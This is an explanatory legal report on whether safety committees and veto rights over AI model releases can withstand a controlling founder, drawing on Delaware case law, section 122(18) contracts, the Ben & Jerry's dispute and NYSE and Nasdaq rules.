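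Viacom's controlling shareholder, National Amusements, prevailed despite the costs. Viacom's *Philippe Dauman Steps Down as President and CEO* describes a settlement, reached within three months, that put all five new directors on an enlarged board. The chief executive, whom National Amusements had also removed as a director, gave up his job. This is only one case, and the fight was over a media company rather than a dangerous product. It also can't show how often the prospect of a public fight deters controlling shareholders, because those cases don't make the news.

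Safety directors who oppose a model's release would delay it longer by staying, refusing to approve it and making the founder remove them than by resigning. If three of them resign together, they will embarrass the founder, but they will also give up the votes that were blocking the release and leave three seats for the founder to fill.

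## What have Delaware courts done when a controller overrode the board?

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a safety veto, so the best guides are cases in which a controlling shareholder, or controller, overrode a board in an ordinary business dispute. Delaware judges test a disputed act first against the statute and the company's documents, and then for fairness, so a founder who follows every rule on removing directors can still lose. Controllers have often prevailed. In the clearest defeat, the controller had broken a written agreement and misled his fellow directors.

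### The right to vote selfishly

Directors have fiduciary duties, meaning they must act carefully and put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Ordinary shareholders have no such duties and can vote as they please. A majority shareholder's position is less clear, because their vote decides what happens to everyone else's investment.

Controllers usually rely on *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1987 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court. A majority shareholder had bought out the minority instead of looking for an outside buyer for the whole company. The court held that the majority shareholder had no duty to sell its shares merely because a sale would profit the minority. It added that shareholders may vote for personal profit, or even from "whim or caprice", as long as they violate no duty to other shareholders. Vice Chancellor Laster complains in *In re Sears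 Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024) that lawyers far too often leave out that condition.

The competing principle comes from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), a case about managers who manipulated a company's procedures to stay in office. The Delaware Supreme Court held that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". It quoted that sentence in *Coster v. UIP* (2023).

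In *Coster*, the board of a real estate services company sold new stock, which diluted a shareholder who owned half of the company and broke a deadlock over electing directors. *Reviewing Board Action Interfering With Director Elections or Stockholder Voting Rights* (Youngwood, Waldman and colleagues, 2023) explains that the court upheld the sale because the board had compelling reasons and no inequitable purpose. According to CCH's *Corporate and commercial case law 2023 in review*, a court in such a case asks whether the board faced a real threat, had proper motives and responded reasonably. *Coster* restrains directors who interfere with shareholders' votes, not a founder who uses votes to remove safety directors.

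### When a controller ties the board's hands

In *Frantz* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a controlling shareholder's bylaw requiring unanimous board decisions. EAC Industries had bought about 51% of Frantz, whose managers wanted to take the company private themselves. The next day, EAC's president delivered signed shareholder consents to Frantz's headquarters. The consents put him on the board and changed the bylaws to require unanimity, which let him block any board decision.

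Four days later, Frantz's managers tried to undo the takeover by transferring 125,000 shares from the company's treasury to an employee share plan. Frantz lent the plan $4.25 million to pay for them. Frantz had about 772,000 shares outstanding, so the transfer would have cut EAC's stake from 51% to about 44%. The directors then ratified the transfer at a meeting that EAC's president could attend only as an observer.

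In *Frantz Mfg. Co. v. EAC Industries* (1985), Chief Justice Christie held that EAC could use the new bylaws to protect its rights as majority shareholder. The directors therefore could not ratify the transfer without the vote of EAC's president. They also lost the protection of the business judgment rule, under which courts normally defer to directors' decisions, because they had acted mainly to keep themselves in control after control had passed to EAC.

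*Frantz* helps a founder more when directors threaten the founder's own votes than when the founder wants to overrule a business decision, because EAC was defending its majority and had done nothing wrong.

In the *Hollinger* case, the controller, Conrad Black, had done a great deal wrong. He controlled the newspaper company Hollinger International through a holding company with 72.8% of the votes and 30.3% of the equity, though his own economic stake was about 15%. In 2003 a large shareholder demanded an investigation into more than $70 million of payments to Black and other executives. When the independent directors were close to removing him from his posts, Black signed an agreement to resign as chief executive, repay certain funds and, as chairman, lead a search for a deal that benefited all shareholders. He also agreed not to sell his holding company in the meantime except under strict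 conditions.

Black broke the agreement almost immediately. The Barclay brothers wanted to buy the *Daily Telegraph* from Hollinger. Black hid their interest from the board and negotiated to sell them his holding company instead. The independent directors considered a poison pill, a device that dilutes a buyer the board has not approved. Black's holding company then changed Hollinger's bylaws by written consent to require a unanimous vote for any significant board decision and to dissolve the committee that the board had created to respond to the sale.

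In *Hollinger International v. Black*, Vice Chancellor Strine (2004) accepted that the statute let shareholders abolish a committee through a bylaw, but he struck down Black's bylaws because their purpose was to stop the board from protecting the company against his misconduct. Strine also blocked the sale to the Barclays and upheld the committee's poison pill. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in April 2005 (Delaware Litigation, *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case*, 2005).

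A founder who abolished a safety committee by bylaw would be doing much the same thing as Black, and the committee's defenders would certainly cite this case. But its facts were extreme. Strine observed that Black could have removed the whole board in November 2003 instead of signing the agreement, though at serious personal risk. He also thought Black would probably have been free to sell his holding company if he had not signed the agreement and had been open with the board. Normally a controller does not have to let a company continue with a plan to sell itself.

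A founder who has signed a promise to respect the safety committee is therefore in a worse position than one who made no such promise. It is less clear whether a published safety policy would count as such a promise. Black made a formal contract with the company to get out of trouble, while a safety policy may only state what the company intends, which it can revise.

### Who gets to act first

Shari Redstone controlled CBS through National Amusements, which owned only about 10.3% of CBS's equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom. On May 13, 2018, a committee of five independent directors decided that the merger would be bad for CBS's other shareholders. They feared that Redstone would replace them and force it through, so they sued the next day to stop her.

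They also called a board meeting for May 17 to consider a dividend of voting shares for every shareholder, including holders of non-voting shares. The dividend would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes from about 80% to about 17% without changing anyone's economic stake. It was to take effect only if the courts approved.

The committee asked the Court of Chancery to stop National Amusements from changing the board or the bylaws before the meeting. About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had already amended the bylaws. The amendment required 90% of the directors to approve a dividend at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. CBS had 14 directors, so a dividend needed 13 votes, and three of the directors were National Amusements' own.

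Chancellor Bouchard (2018), in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al*, refused the committee's request. He accepted that the committee had at least a non-frivolous claim that Redstone had breached her duties, particularly because CBS had told investors for years that it was committed to an independent board. But no one could cite a case in which a court had issued such an order, and an earlier decision clearly supported a controller's right to act first to protect its control. He also found that the harm would not be irreparable, because the court could later set aside an improper bylaw, reverse an improper removal or provide a remedy for an unfair merger.

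The board then voted 11 to 3 for the dividend, according to RBR's *CBS Shares Slide As Redstone Wins First Court Fight*. That was 79% of the directors, too few to approve it under the new bylaw. Kotler and McDonald, whose firm represented National Amusements, explain in *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (2018) that the two sides settled before trial and no court decided whether the bylaw was valid.

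If courts follow the same approach at an AI company, the founder can replace the safety committee first and defend the decision later. This is a bigger problem for a safety committee than it was for CBS's directors, because a court can reinstate directors but can't recall a model that strangers have downloaded. The committee would therefore have a stronger argument for an emergency order, though the argument would be weaker if the model ran only on the company's own computers, because the company could switch it off. In either case, the committee would have to show that the harm was imminent and not speculative, and the founder and the committee probably disagree about the size of the danger.

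Like CBS's directors, the directors of the example company could also try to dilute the founder, in this case by issuing another 100 million one-vote shares. Bouchard cited a line of cases that leaves room for a board to dilute a controller who is about to violate a duty. But the safety committee has only three of the seven board votes. The directors also could not safely hide the plan from the founder. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), the Court of Chancery faulted a board for hiding such a plan from a controller who could have removed directors to stop it. A founder who knew of the plan would probably remove directors to block it.

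### Overruling a committee in good faith

*Sears Hometown* is the closest case to a founder removing a safety committee, because the controller removed committee members over a disagreement about risk. Edward Lampert, an investor, controlled a majority of Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores. The company's roughly 500 Hometown stores were losing more money every year, while its Outlet stores had just made their first profit after several years of losses. A committee of three independent directors backed a plan to close Hometown, sell all its inventory within eight weeks and keep Outlet. The committee's financial adviser valued the shares at up to $9.58 each under this plan, when they were trading below $2.

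Lampert thought the plan would be a disaster. Independent dealers ran nearly all the Hometown stores, and closing them would break the dealers' contracts. Management had assumed this would cost the company very little. It had based its sales estimates on earlier closures of 20 or 30 stores at a time, mostly with the dealers' agreement.

The committee told Lampert it would start the closures unless he agreed to a deal by April 15, 2019. He offered $2.25 a share for the whole company, and the committee asked for $9.50. On the day of the deadline, he used his votes to change the bylaws so that the closure plan needed approval from 90% of the board at two votes at least 30 business days apart. He also removed the two of the three committee members who had argued with him most. He replaced them with two people suggested by a friend whose fund had provided most of the financing for another of his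 deals.

Minority shareholders argued that a controller always acts wrongfully when it uses its votes to block a decision that belongs to the board. Laster rejected this because the Delaware Supreme Court had allowed EAC to do much the same in *Frantz*. But he also rejected the view that controllers have no duties when they vote.

He distinguished between preserving the status quo and changing it. A controller can refuse to vote for a change, or vote against it, for purely selfish reasons. In *Thorpe v. CERBCO* (1996), for example, the controllers were entitled to veto a sale that would have transformed their company, although they had breached their duties by interfering in the board's negotiations. A controller who uses votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or its minority shareholders, either intentionally or through gross negligence. Directors' duties are more demanding,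 because they must actively try to promote the company's interests.

To decide whether Lampert had met these duties, Laster used enhanced scrutiny, a test that courts had developed for directors in situations that might subtly bias them. He had found no earlier case that applied it to a controller who changed bylaws or removed directors. The controller has to prove two things:

1. **A legitimate objective.** The controller acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for thinking that action was necessary. The objective must be the one the controller had at the time, not one that lawyers found later.
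2. **Reasonable means.** The controller's response fell within a range of reasonable choices. It doesn't have to be the choice that the judge would have made.

Lampert passed both parts of the test. He had no detailed written analysis, but he had decades of experience in retail and had seen several large chains go bankrupt. He had raised his concerns with management, the full board and the committee before he acted. As the largest shareholder, he also had the most to lose. His bylaw dealt with only one plan, and he left the rest of the board in place. Laster thought removing one director might have been enough, but he didn't hold this against Lampert. Lampert's position also got some support from the company's 2022 bankruptcy, when it sold the inventory of 121 stores for much less than it had expected.

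Lampert lost over the buyout that followed. The one remaining committee member considered suing him, but expected a lawsuit to take a year or more and saw a deal as the only realistic option. Lampert then bought the company for $2.25 a share, plus extra payments if the Outlet stores sold for enough. Because he was buying out the minority, he had to prove entire fairness, meaning he had dealt fairly and paid a fair price. Honest belief is no defense under this test. Laster found that Lampert had underpaid for Hometown's inventory and that removing the directors had given him an unfair advantage in the negotiations. The January 2024 ruling awarded the minority $1.78 a share, or about $18.3 million before interest.

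### If the founder removes the safety committee

Suppose the example company's safety committee refuses to approve a model, and the founder removes all three members and elects replacements who will approve it. The founder is using votes to change the status quo, so Laster's two duties apply. The founder might reply that an AI company normally releases models, so the committee's refusal is the change. This would be harder to argue if the certificate or bylaws required the committee's approval. In Laster's reading of *Hollinger*, Black's signed agreement defined the status quo, and he breached his duties by using his votes to change it.

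The duties protect the company and its minority shareholders, not the public. If the removed directors believed that a model would help criminals attack hospitals, they would have to show that releasing it would also hurt the company, for instance through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. If the model is very profitable and the harm falls on the public, the minority shareholders may have no loss to sue over. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider other people's interests, but Sears Hometown was an ordinary company.

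A court would probably consider the founder's objective legitimate. Laster accepted that a controller may act within the law to protect the company's long-term value. A founder could argue that a delay would let competitors take the market, or that the committee had misread the test results. Expertise would help the founder, as it helped Lampert. But a founder who ignored the committee's evidence, or never asked to see it, would risk a finding of gross negligence.

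The founder's choice of means could be harder to defend. The veto requires only two approvals, so a founder who removed all three members would have to explain why removing two was not enough. Plaintiffs could also ask why the founder didn't pay for an outside review or release the model to a few customers first. Lampert's bylaw gave him time and kept his options open, whereas publishing a model can't be undone. Even so, the founder only needs to have chosen reasonably, and courts are reluctant to second-guess technical judgments.

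The table shows how the result might change with the founder's conduct.

| What the founder did | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the evidence, honestly disagreed about the risk and gained only as a shareholder | The removals in *Sears Hometown* | The founder probably wins |
| Broke a signed promise to respect the committee, or hid test results from it | *Hollinger* | A court may undo what the founder did |
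| Released the model partly to benefit another company that the founder owns | The buyout in *Sears Hometown* | The founder may have to prove that the deal was fair |
| Knew that the release would seriously harm the company | Laster's rule against intentional harm | The founder probably loses |

Most real disputes would probably resemble the first row, at least on paper, because people who build AI models disagree sincerely about how dangerous they are. A founder who wants to release a model can usually find experts who think it is safe. The safety directors could still be right, but they would have to prove more than poor judgment by the founder.

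In the second row, a founder's dishonesty matters as much as the promise. Laster's test is meant to expose pretexts, so a message in which the founder admitted the committee was right about the danger could decide the case. A founder might also remove the committee because it was investigating the founder's own conduct, such as a false statement to regulators about a model. That would look much more like Black's attempt to disable his board than like Lampert's disagreement over store closures.

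A private benefit can be less obvious than a buyout. The founder might own a robotics company that will get the model cheaply, or a data center business that will host it. A rise in the value of the founder's shares is not a private benefit, because other shareholders gain in proportion. Lampert also had business agreements with Sears Hometown, but Laster found that they mostly favored the company and gave Lampert no way to extract value from it.

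The founder's role after the removals also matters, because Laster was judging what Lampert did as a shareholder. A controller who goes on to direct the board's decisions takes on a director's duties. If the founder elected new committee members and left the decision to them, a court would look separately at whether they had made it properly. If the founder told them to approve the model, or gave the order as chief executive, the founder would have to meet the stricter standard.

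*Sears Hometown* is a trial court's decision, and Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* points out that it left open whether enhanced scrutiny applies to a controller who acts on a "clear day", meaning before any dispute has arisen. A founder who replaced the safety directors six months before a controversial model was ready might therefore face a more lenient test than one who waited for them to refuse.

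Even a founder who would lose at trial may have time to release the model first. The founder of the example company could have it on sale in a day. Laster ruled on Lampert's actions almost five years after they happened. The court in *Hollinger* moved much faster, but it still took about a month after Black's holding company changed the bylaws to hold a trial and rule.

### What Senate Bill 21 changed

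Delaware made it harder to sue controllers in March 2025, when it amended section 144 of its corporation law through Senate Bill 21. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, by Neff, Gerber and colleagues, the legislature was responding to several controversial Court of Chancery decisions. Supporters also worried that companies would leave for other states.

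The bill narrowed the definition of a controller. Courts had previously treated a shareholder with less than half of the votes as a controller if that person in fact controlled the business, whatever the size of their stake. Such a shareholder must now also hold at least a third of the votes. Anyone who holds a majority of the votes, or has a right to choose a majority of the board, still counts automatically. The founder of the example company, with 52.6%, is therefore a controller, but a founder and chief executive with 30% generally would not be, however loyal the directors were.

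Section 144 now also protects controllers from damages for breaching the duty of care, which greatly weakens Laster's rule on gross negligence. If a founder carelessly forced out the safety committee and the release ruined the company, the other shareholders could no longer recover their losses by proving carelessness alone. They would need to show disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or an improper personal benefit. The limit applies only to damages, so a court that acted in time could still order the founder to reverse a careless decision.

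The third change created safe harbors, procedures that protect a deal from challenge when the controller has a conflict of interest. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), the controller can avoid both damages and a court order against the deal if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve it. A buyout that takes a company private needs both approvals to qualify. Lampert's buyout had no separate vote of the minority shareholders, so he would still have had to prove that it was fair.

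The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the changes on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, had challenged them soon after they became law. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the safe harbors did not unconstitutionally take away the Court of Chancery's power to judge fairness, and that the bill did not unconstitutionally eliminate claims that shareholders already had when it passed. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state, reports that the decision was unanimous.

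The safe harbors probably don't cover the removal of safety directors, because that is a shareholder's vote and not a deal with the company. They could cover a deal that follows the removal. For example, if the founder's robotics company wanted cheap access to the model that the old committee blocked, the founder could elect new directors with no ties to either company, and the board could ask them to review the deal. Owing their seats to the founder would not by itself disqualify them. If they were properly informed, had the power to say no and approved the deal in good faith, the other shareholders would have little to challenge except the removals.

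## Can the company bind itself by contract?

A contract could let an outside party, whom the founder can't vote out, enforce the veto. The company would promise that party, perhaps an investor or a charity, not to release a model until a named body approves it. The founder could still replace directors and rewrite the bylaws, but the promise would bind the company because its contracts survive a change of directors. If the company released a model without approval, the outside party could sue for breach. A board can also sign a contract without a shareholder vote, so this kind of veto is easier to adopt than one in the certificate.

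The difficulty is section 141(a), which gives the board of a Delaware company the power to manage it. Until recently it was unclear how much of that power a board could give up by contract.

### A founder's veto goes to court

The main case concerns a founder's veto over his company's board. Ken Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014 while holding 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The day before trading began, he and three affiliates signed an agreement with the company. Morris James' *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) describes its main terms. The board needed his approval in advance for 18 categories of decision. The company had to help him choose a majority of the board even if he no longer had a majority of the votes, and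 it had to give his designees a proportionate number of seats on any committee.

A pension fund bought shares in November 2014 and sued in March 2023. Vice Chancellor Laster ruled for the fund in two February 2024 opinions in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. In the first, Laster (2024) held that laches, a doctrine that lets courts refuse claims brought unreasonably late, can't save a contract term that is void, meaning that it never had any legal effect. In the second, he held that the disputed terms were void because they limited the board's authority by contract, when section 141(a) required the company to do so in its certificate.

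The Delaware legislature responded later that year with *DE SB313*, which added section 122(18) to the corporation law. The section expressly allows companies to make such contracts with their shareholders.

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that a term is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result. Moelis & Company could have put the founder's rights in its certificate, so the terms were at most voidable, which means they stood unless someone challenged them in time. Mondaq reports that the fund's claim arose in 2014 and that it had about three years to sue, by analogy with the usual time limit for lawsuits, but it waited almost nine.

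The court didn't decide whether the terms would have survived a prompt challenge, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) adds that the court avoided any substantive discussion of section 122(18). But the court's ruling on delay could help a safety veto. A founder who agrees to one and challenges it five years later may be too late to argue that the board had no power to sign.

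### What section 122(18) allows

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* now lets a company agree with a shareholder not to take a specified action, or to take it only with the consent of a named person or body. The company can also promise that other people, including its directors, will or won't do something.

The contract can require consent from a body other than the shareholder who signs it. An AI company could promise an investor that it won't release a model without approval from its own safety committee or from an outside panel of experts. The panel is safer because, if the contract names only the committee, the founder can replace the committee's members and the new members can approve the model without a breach.

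The section sets three conditions:

- **The counterparty.** The other party must be a current or prospective shareholder, or someone who owns shares through another person's name, and must sign in that capacity. A charity with no shares and no plan to get any wouldn't qualify, but the company could sell it one.
- **The exchange.** The company must receive something in return, and its board decides the minimum. A shareholder's agreement to do something, or to refrain from doing it, can be enough. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* points out that a contract without this exchange falls outside the section, so the board should record what it decided.
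- **The content.** A term is unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the certificate, or if it would have been unlawful in the certificate.

A contract term doesn't fail the last condition merely because it restricts a power that the statute or the certificate gives the board. This answers the objection that a safety veto takes too much authority from the board.

But the founder might be able to use the same condition to escape the contract. After electing a friendly board, the founder could amend the certificate to forbid outside approval of model releases, then argue that the contract conflicts with it. The statute doesn't address later amendments. A court might well refuse to allow this, but it would be sensible to have the company promise not to attempt it.

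Directors' duties are another limit. Jenner & Block notes that shareholders can still sue over actions that follow a valid contract. If the panel refuses a release that the company needs to survive, shareholders may sue directors who obey the panel. If the directors ignore the panel, the company is liable for breach of contract even if they had good reasons.

A company could also make its promise to someone who owns no shares, such as an insurer. Section 122(13) gives companies a general power to make contracts, but it lacks the words in section 122(18) that set section 141(a) aside, so the founder could argue that the promise was an unlawful attempt to take over the board's job. The company could reduce that risk cheaply by selling the insurer one share.

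Founders can use section 122(18) too. The example company could promise its founder that it won't delay any model for more than a month without the founder's consent. The founder could keep that right even after selling most of his or her shares and losing the majority. Directors whom the founder elected would decide what the company should get in return. Other shareholders could challenge the deal as unfair, but they would need to act quickly, and approval by disinterested directors might protect it under section 144. Anyone negotiating a safety contract should therefore ask the company to confirm that it has made no conflicting promise and won't make one.

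### Who would enforce the promise?

The ideal counterparty doesn't depend on the founder, can afford a lawsuit and is willing to bring one. Few candidates meet all three conditions.

| Counterparty | Why it might sue | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | A dangerous release could reduce the value of its shares | It may profit from the release |
| Cloud provider or customer with shares | It could share the blame for an accident | It wants to sell or use the model |
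| Employees with shares | They may learn of the danger first | The company can dismiss them |
| Charity with one share | It gains almost nothing from a release | It may have little money, or depend on the founder's donations |

State attorneys general and national security agencies also make agreements with companies, and they have public powers that private parties lack. Among private parties, a charity is probably the best counterparty if the founder neither funds it nor appoints its trustees. The company could agree to pay the charity's legal costs. Two counterparties with separate rights to sue would be better than one.

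### What could a court order?

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, which compensate the other party for its loss. This works badly for a safety veto. A charity with one share loses almost nothing when the company releases a model, even if the release seriously harms the public, and an investor might profit from it.

The contract could set damages in advance, but courts generally won't enforce an amount that is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. The founder might also decide that the damages are worth paying. If releasing a model early would earn the company $500 million and the contract sets damages at $50 million, the company comes out $450 million ahead by breaking the contract.

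The counterparty therefore needs an injunction, a court order that stops the release. It would normally have to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't repair. Contracts often state that any breach would cause such harm, though a judge may still want evidence. The court may also have to issue the order before the release, so the contract should require the company to give the counterparty several weeks' notice and the panel's written decision. Without these, the counterparty might not learn of the breach until the company announces the launch.

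### Could the company renegotiate?

A founder-controlled board can't cancel the contract alone, but it can amend it if the counterparty agrees, so the founder can bargain for a change. An investor might give up the veto in exchange for cheaper shares, and a charity might do so for a large donation. The contract could make this harder by also requiring the outside panel to agree to any change.

The counterparty could also weaken the veto by doing nothing. If it ignored three releases that the panel hadn't approved, the company might argue that the counterparty had waived its right to object to a fourth. A clause that recognizes only written waivers would help, but the counterparty should still object to the first unapproved release.

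### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, has been a test of such a promise for 25 years. It isn't a Delaware company, so section 122(18) doesn't apply, but its board had something close to a veto over releases.

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The merger agreement, which co-founder Ben Cohen later filed in court (*Declaration of Ben Cohen*, 2022), gave Ben & Jerry's a board of 11, including seven independent directors who chose their own successors. Conopco, the Unilever subsidiary that became the sole shareholder, promised to elect those successors and not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

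The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand. It could stop the chief executive from introducing a new product if a majority reasonably found it inconsistent with the essential integrity of the brand. Conopco was responsible for finance, operations and anything else the agreement didn't give the board. It also appointed the chief executive, after consulting a committee of directors.

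Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board "is not going away", according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The brief, which the foundation filed jointly with the directors, credits the board with saving a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients.

The relationship broke down after Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In June 2022 Unilever announced that it had sold the Israeli business to a local licensee so that sales could continue. The Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, with both Unilever appointees against (Fortune 2022). In August Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the deal while the case went on, because Ben & Jerry's hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (Just Food). Yet the parties had accepted in the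 merger agreement that a breach would cause irreparable damage and justify an injunction. A charity that wanted to stop an AI release shouldn't rely on such a clause without evidence of the danger.

The two sides settled in December 2022, and Unilever again promised to respect the board's authority. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements about the war in Gaza. They later alleged that it had also forced out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with them. Their brief alleges that Peter ter Kulve, who became head of Unilever's ice cream business, told Stever, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

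In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum soon introduced a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors that counted years already served. The limit forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

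The directors argue that the changes amounted to Magnum removing them without the written request that the merger agreement required. Unilever says the changes lawfully applied governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Magnum has accused Mittal of abusive and unprofessional conduct, and she is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

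On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors had warned that this reading would make their authority illusory. Only Unilever or a chief executive it had appointed could then sue for Ben & Jerry's, so Unilever would in effect have to sue itself. Castel accepted that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). But he held that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that suing for the company wasn't among them.

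Castel did let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules, and two claims about missed payments survived in full. The difference probably comes from the wording of the 2000 merger agreement. It gave individual directors the right to sue over removals and appointments. It also let two named people enforce some of the promises about employees and a fund for small businesses, with Conopco paying their reasonable legal fees. But it gave no individual the right to enforce the board's powers over the mission and the brand, including its veto.

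Even the challenge over their seats moved slowly. Mittal had been off the board for eight months, long enough for an AI company to release several models, when Castel allowed the challenge to proceed. Castel had not yet decided whether the new rules were valid.

A charity with its own contract should be in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's directors. Those directors were trying to enforce a promise that Unilever's subsidiary had made to a company it then owned outright, with no minority shareholders to object. The founder of the example company would have no say over whether the charity sued. The charity would still need an express right to enforce the release clause itself. The contract should also treat new term limits or eligibility rules for the panel as breaches.

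The cost of a lawsuit could still keep a charity from enforcing the contract. Cohen told Fortune (2026) that it is hard to fight a much bigger company with "all the money in the world for lawyers", and he has turned to protests and a threatened boycott instead. A small charity would have the same problem against an AI company, unless the contract required the company to pay the charity's legal fees as the case proceeded.

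## What do stock exchange rules require of founder-controlled AI companies?

To list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) or Nasdaq, a company signs a contract to follow the exchange's rules on boards, committees and voting rights, and its founder can't easily rewrite that contract. If the company breaks the rules, the exchange can delist it, or stop trading its shares. The rules require even founder-controlled companies to keep one independent committee, which deals with accounting. Neither exchange requires a safety committee or stops a founder from abolishing one.

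### What a controlled company can skip

NYSE's board rules are in section 303A of its manual, and Nasdaq's are in its 5600 series. An ordinary company on either exchange needs:

- a majority of independent directors on the board
- independent directors to choose or recommend the company's candidates for the board
- an independent committee to set or recommend executives' pay
- an audit committee of at least three independent directors, to oversee the company's accounts and its outside auditor

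A controlled company needs only the last of these. According to NYSE (2026), a company is controlled if one person, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. It must tell investors which exemptions it uses. Its independent directors must still meet without management, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026).

The example company qualifies for the exemptions because its founder has 52.6% of the votes, so it is allowed to have only three independent directors out of seven. If it issued another 100 million one-vote shares, the founder would have exactly half of the votes and the exemptions would end. The NYSE would then give the company a year to find a fourth independent director, and the founder would probably still have enough votes to choose that person.

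Giving up the exemption on choosing candidates would add little protection for a safety committee. The exemption lets the founder decide whom the company nominates, but even if independent directors made that choice, the founder could nominate other people and elect them.

NYSE's independence test doesn't help much either. A director who owes the seat to the founder can pass it, as with Delaware's test, and even a large shareholding doesn't disqualify a director by itself.

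### The one committee a founder has to keep

The audit committee is different because federal law requires it. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Under Rule 10A-3, which implements the Act, exchanges must delist a company that lacks a proper audit committee and doesn't fix the problem. Members can't take consulting fees from the company or be its affiliates, which rules out a controlling shareholder. The committee hires and oversees the auditor, can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, and must have a way for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously.

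Neither exchange has adopted a similar rule to protect safety committees. Such a rule could give them a budget, their own technical advisers and a confidential way to hear from researchers, and make delisting the penalty for abolishing them.

Even the audit rule protects only the committee, so a founder can replace all three members with other independent directors. The accounts still have a second safeguard, because an outside auditor must sign them and faces lawsuits and professional penalties for approving false ones. A safety committee has no such backup unless the company also needs an outside evaluator's approval.

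If a company gave its audit committee the veto over models, the founder couldn't abolish the committee but could take away the veto, because the federal rule covers only the committee's accounting work. NYSE rules also require audit committees to discuss how the company assesses and manages risk, but this doesn't give them the power to stop a product. Many audit committee members are accountants or former finance chiefs, who may know little about AI.

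### Giving someone more votes after listing

NYSE and Nasdaq both let a company list with share classes that carry unequal votes, but their voting rights policies (section 313 of NYSE's manual and Nasdaq Rule 5640) limit what it can do afterward. Nasdaq's policy, as published in the Federal Register (1994), bars a company from "disparately" reducing or restricting existing shareholders' votes, for example by issuing new super-voting shares.

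The exchanges' voting rights policies began as a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1988. A federal court struck the rule down two years later because the SEC had no authority to regulate how companies divide votes, and the exchanges then adopted similar rules. Because the policies protect existing holders of listed shares, a founder who wants ten votes a share should arrange this before the company goes public.

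Tesla has a single class of shares. Its board said it wanted Elon Musk to have 25% of the votes. Law professor Ann Lipton writes on LexBlog that, because of Nasdaq's voting rights policy, Tesla couldn't give him the votes alone and had to give him the stock that went with them.

A company that already has two share classes has more, but not complete, freedom. In a 1999 ruling, NYSE considered a company whose controlling shareholder had about 56% of the votes. The company wanted to buy other businesses with one-vote shares, but the controller refused to let his voting power fall below half, so it proposed to swap some of his one-vote shares for 30-vote shares. NYSE accepted that the company had a good business reason for the acquisitions but rejected the swap because its main purpose was to entrench him.

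The example company would face the same objection if it issued 100 million one-vote shares and then gave its founder 10 million more ten-vote shares to offset the dilution. The founder would have 1.1 billion of 2.1 billion votes, or 52.4%. But the policy generally allows a company to issue more of an existing high-vote class to raise money or under a stock option plan. If the founder paid a fair price for the shares and the company needed the cash, the exchange might allow the deal.

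A controller can also try to sell shares without losing votes. Clearway Energy's controller had 55% of the votes. The company proposed to convert its publicly traded one-vote shares into shares with a hundredth of a vote, which would have raised the controller's share of the votes. To prevent this, some of the controller's shares would go into a trust and be voted the way other shareholders voted. Lipton explains that shares could move in and out of the trust, so the controller could sell part of its stake and still have 55% of the votes. A pension fund sued, and Clearway changed the plan.

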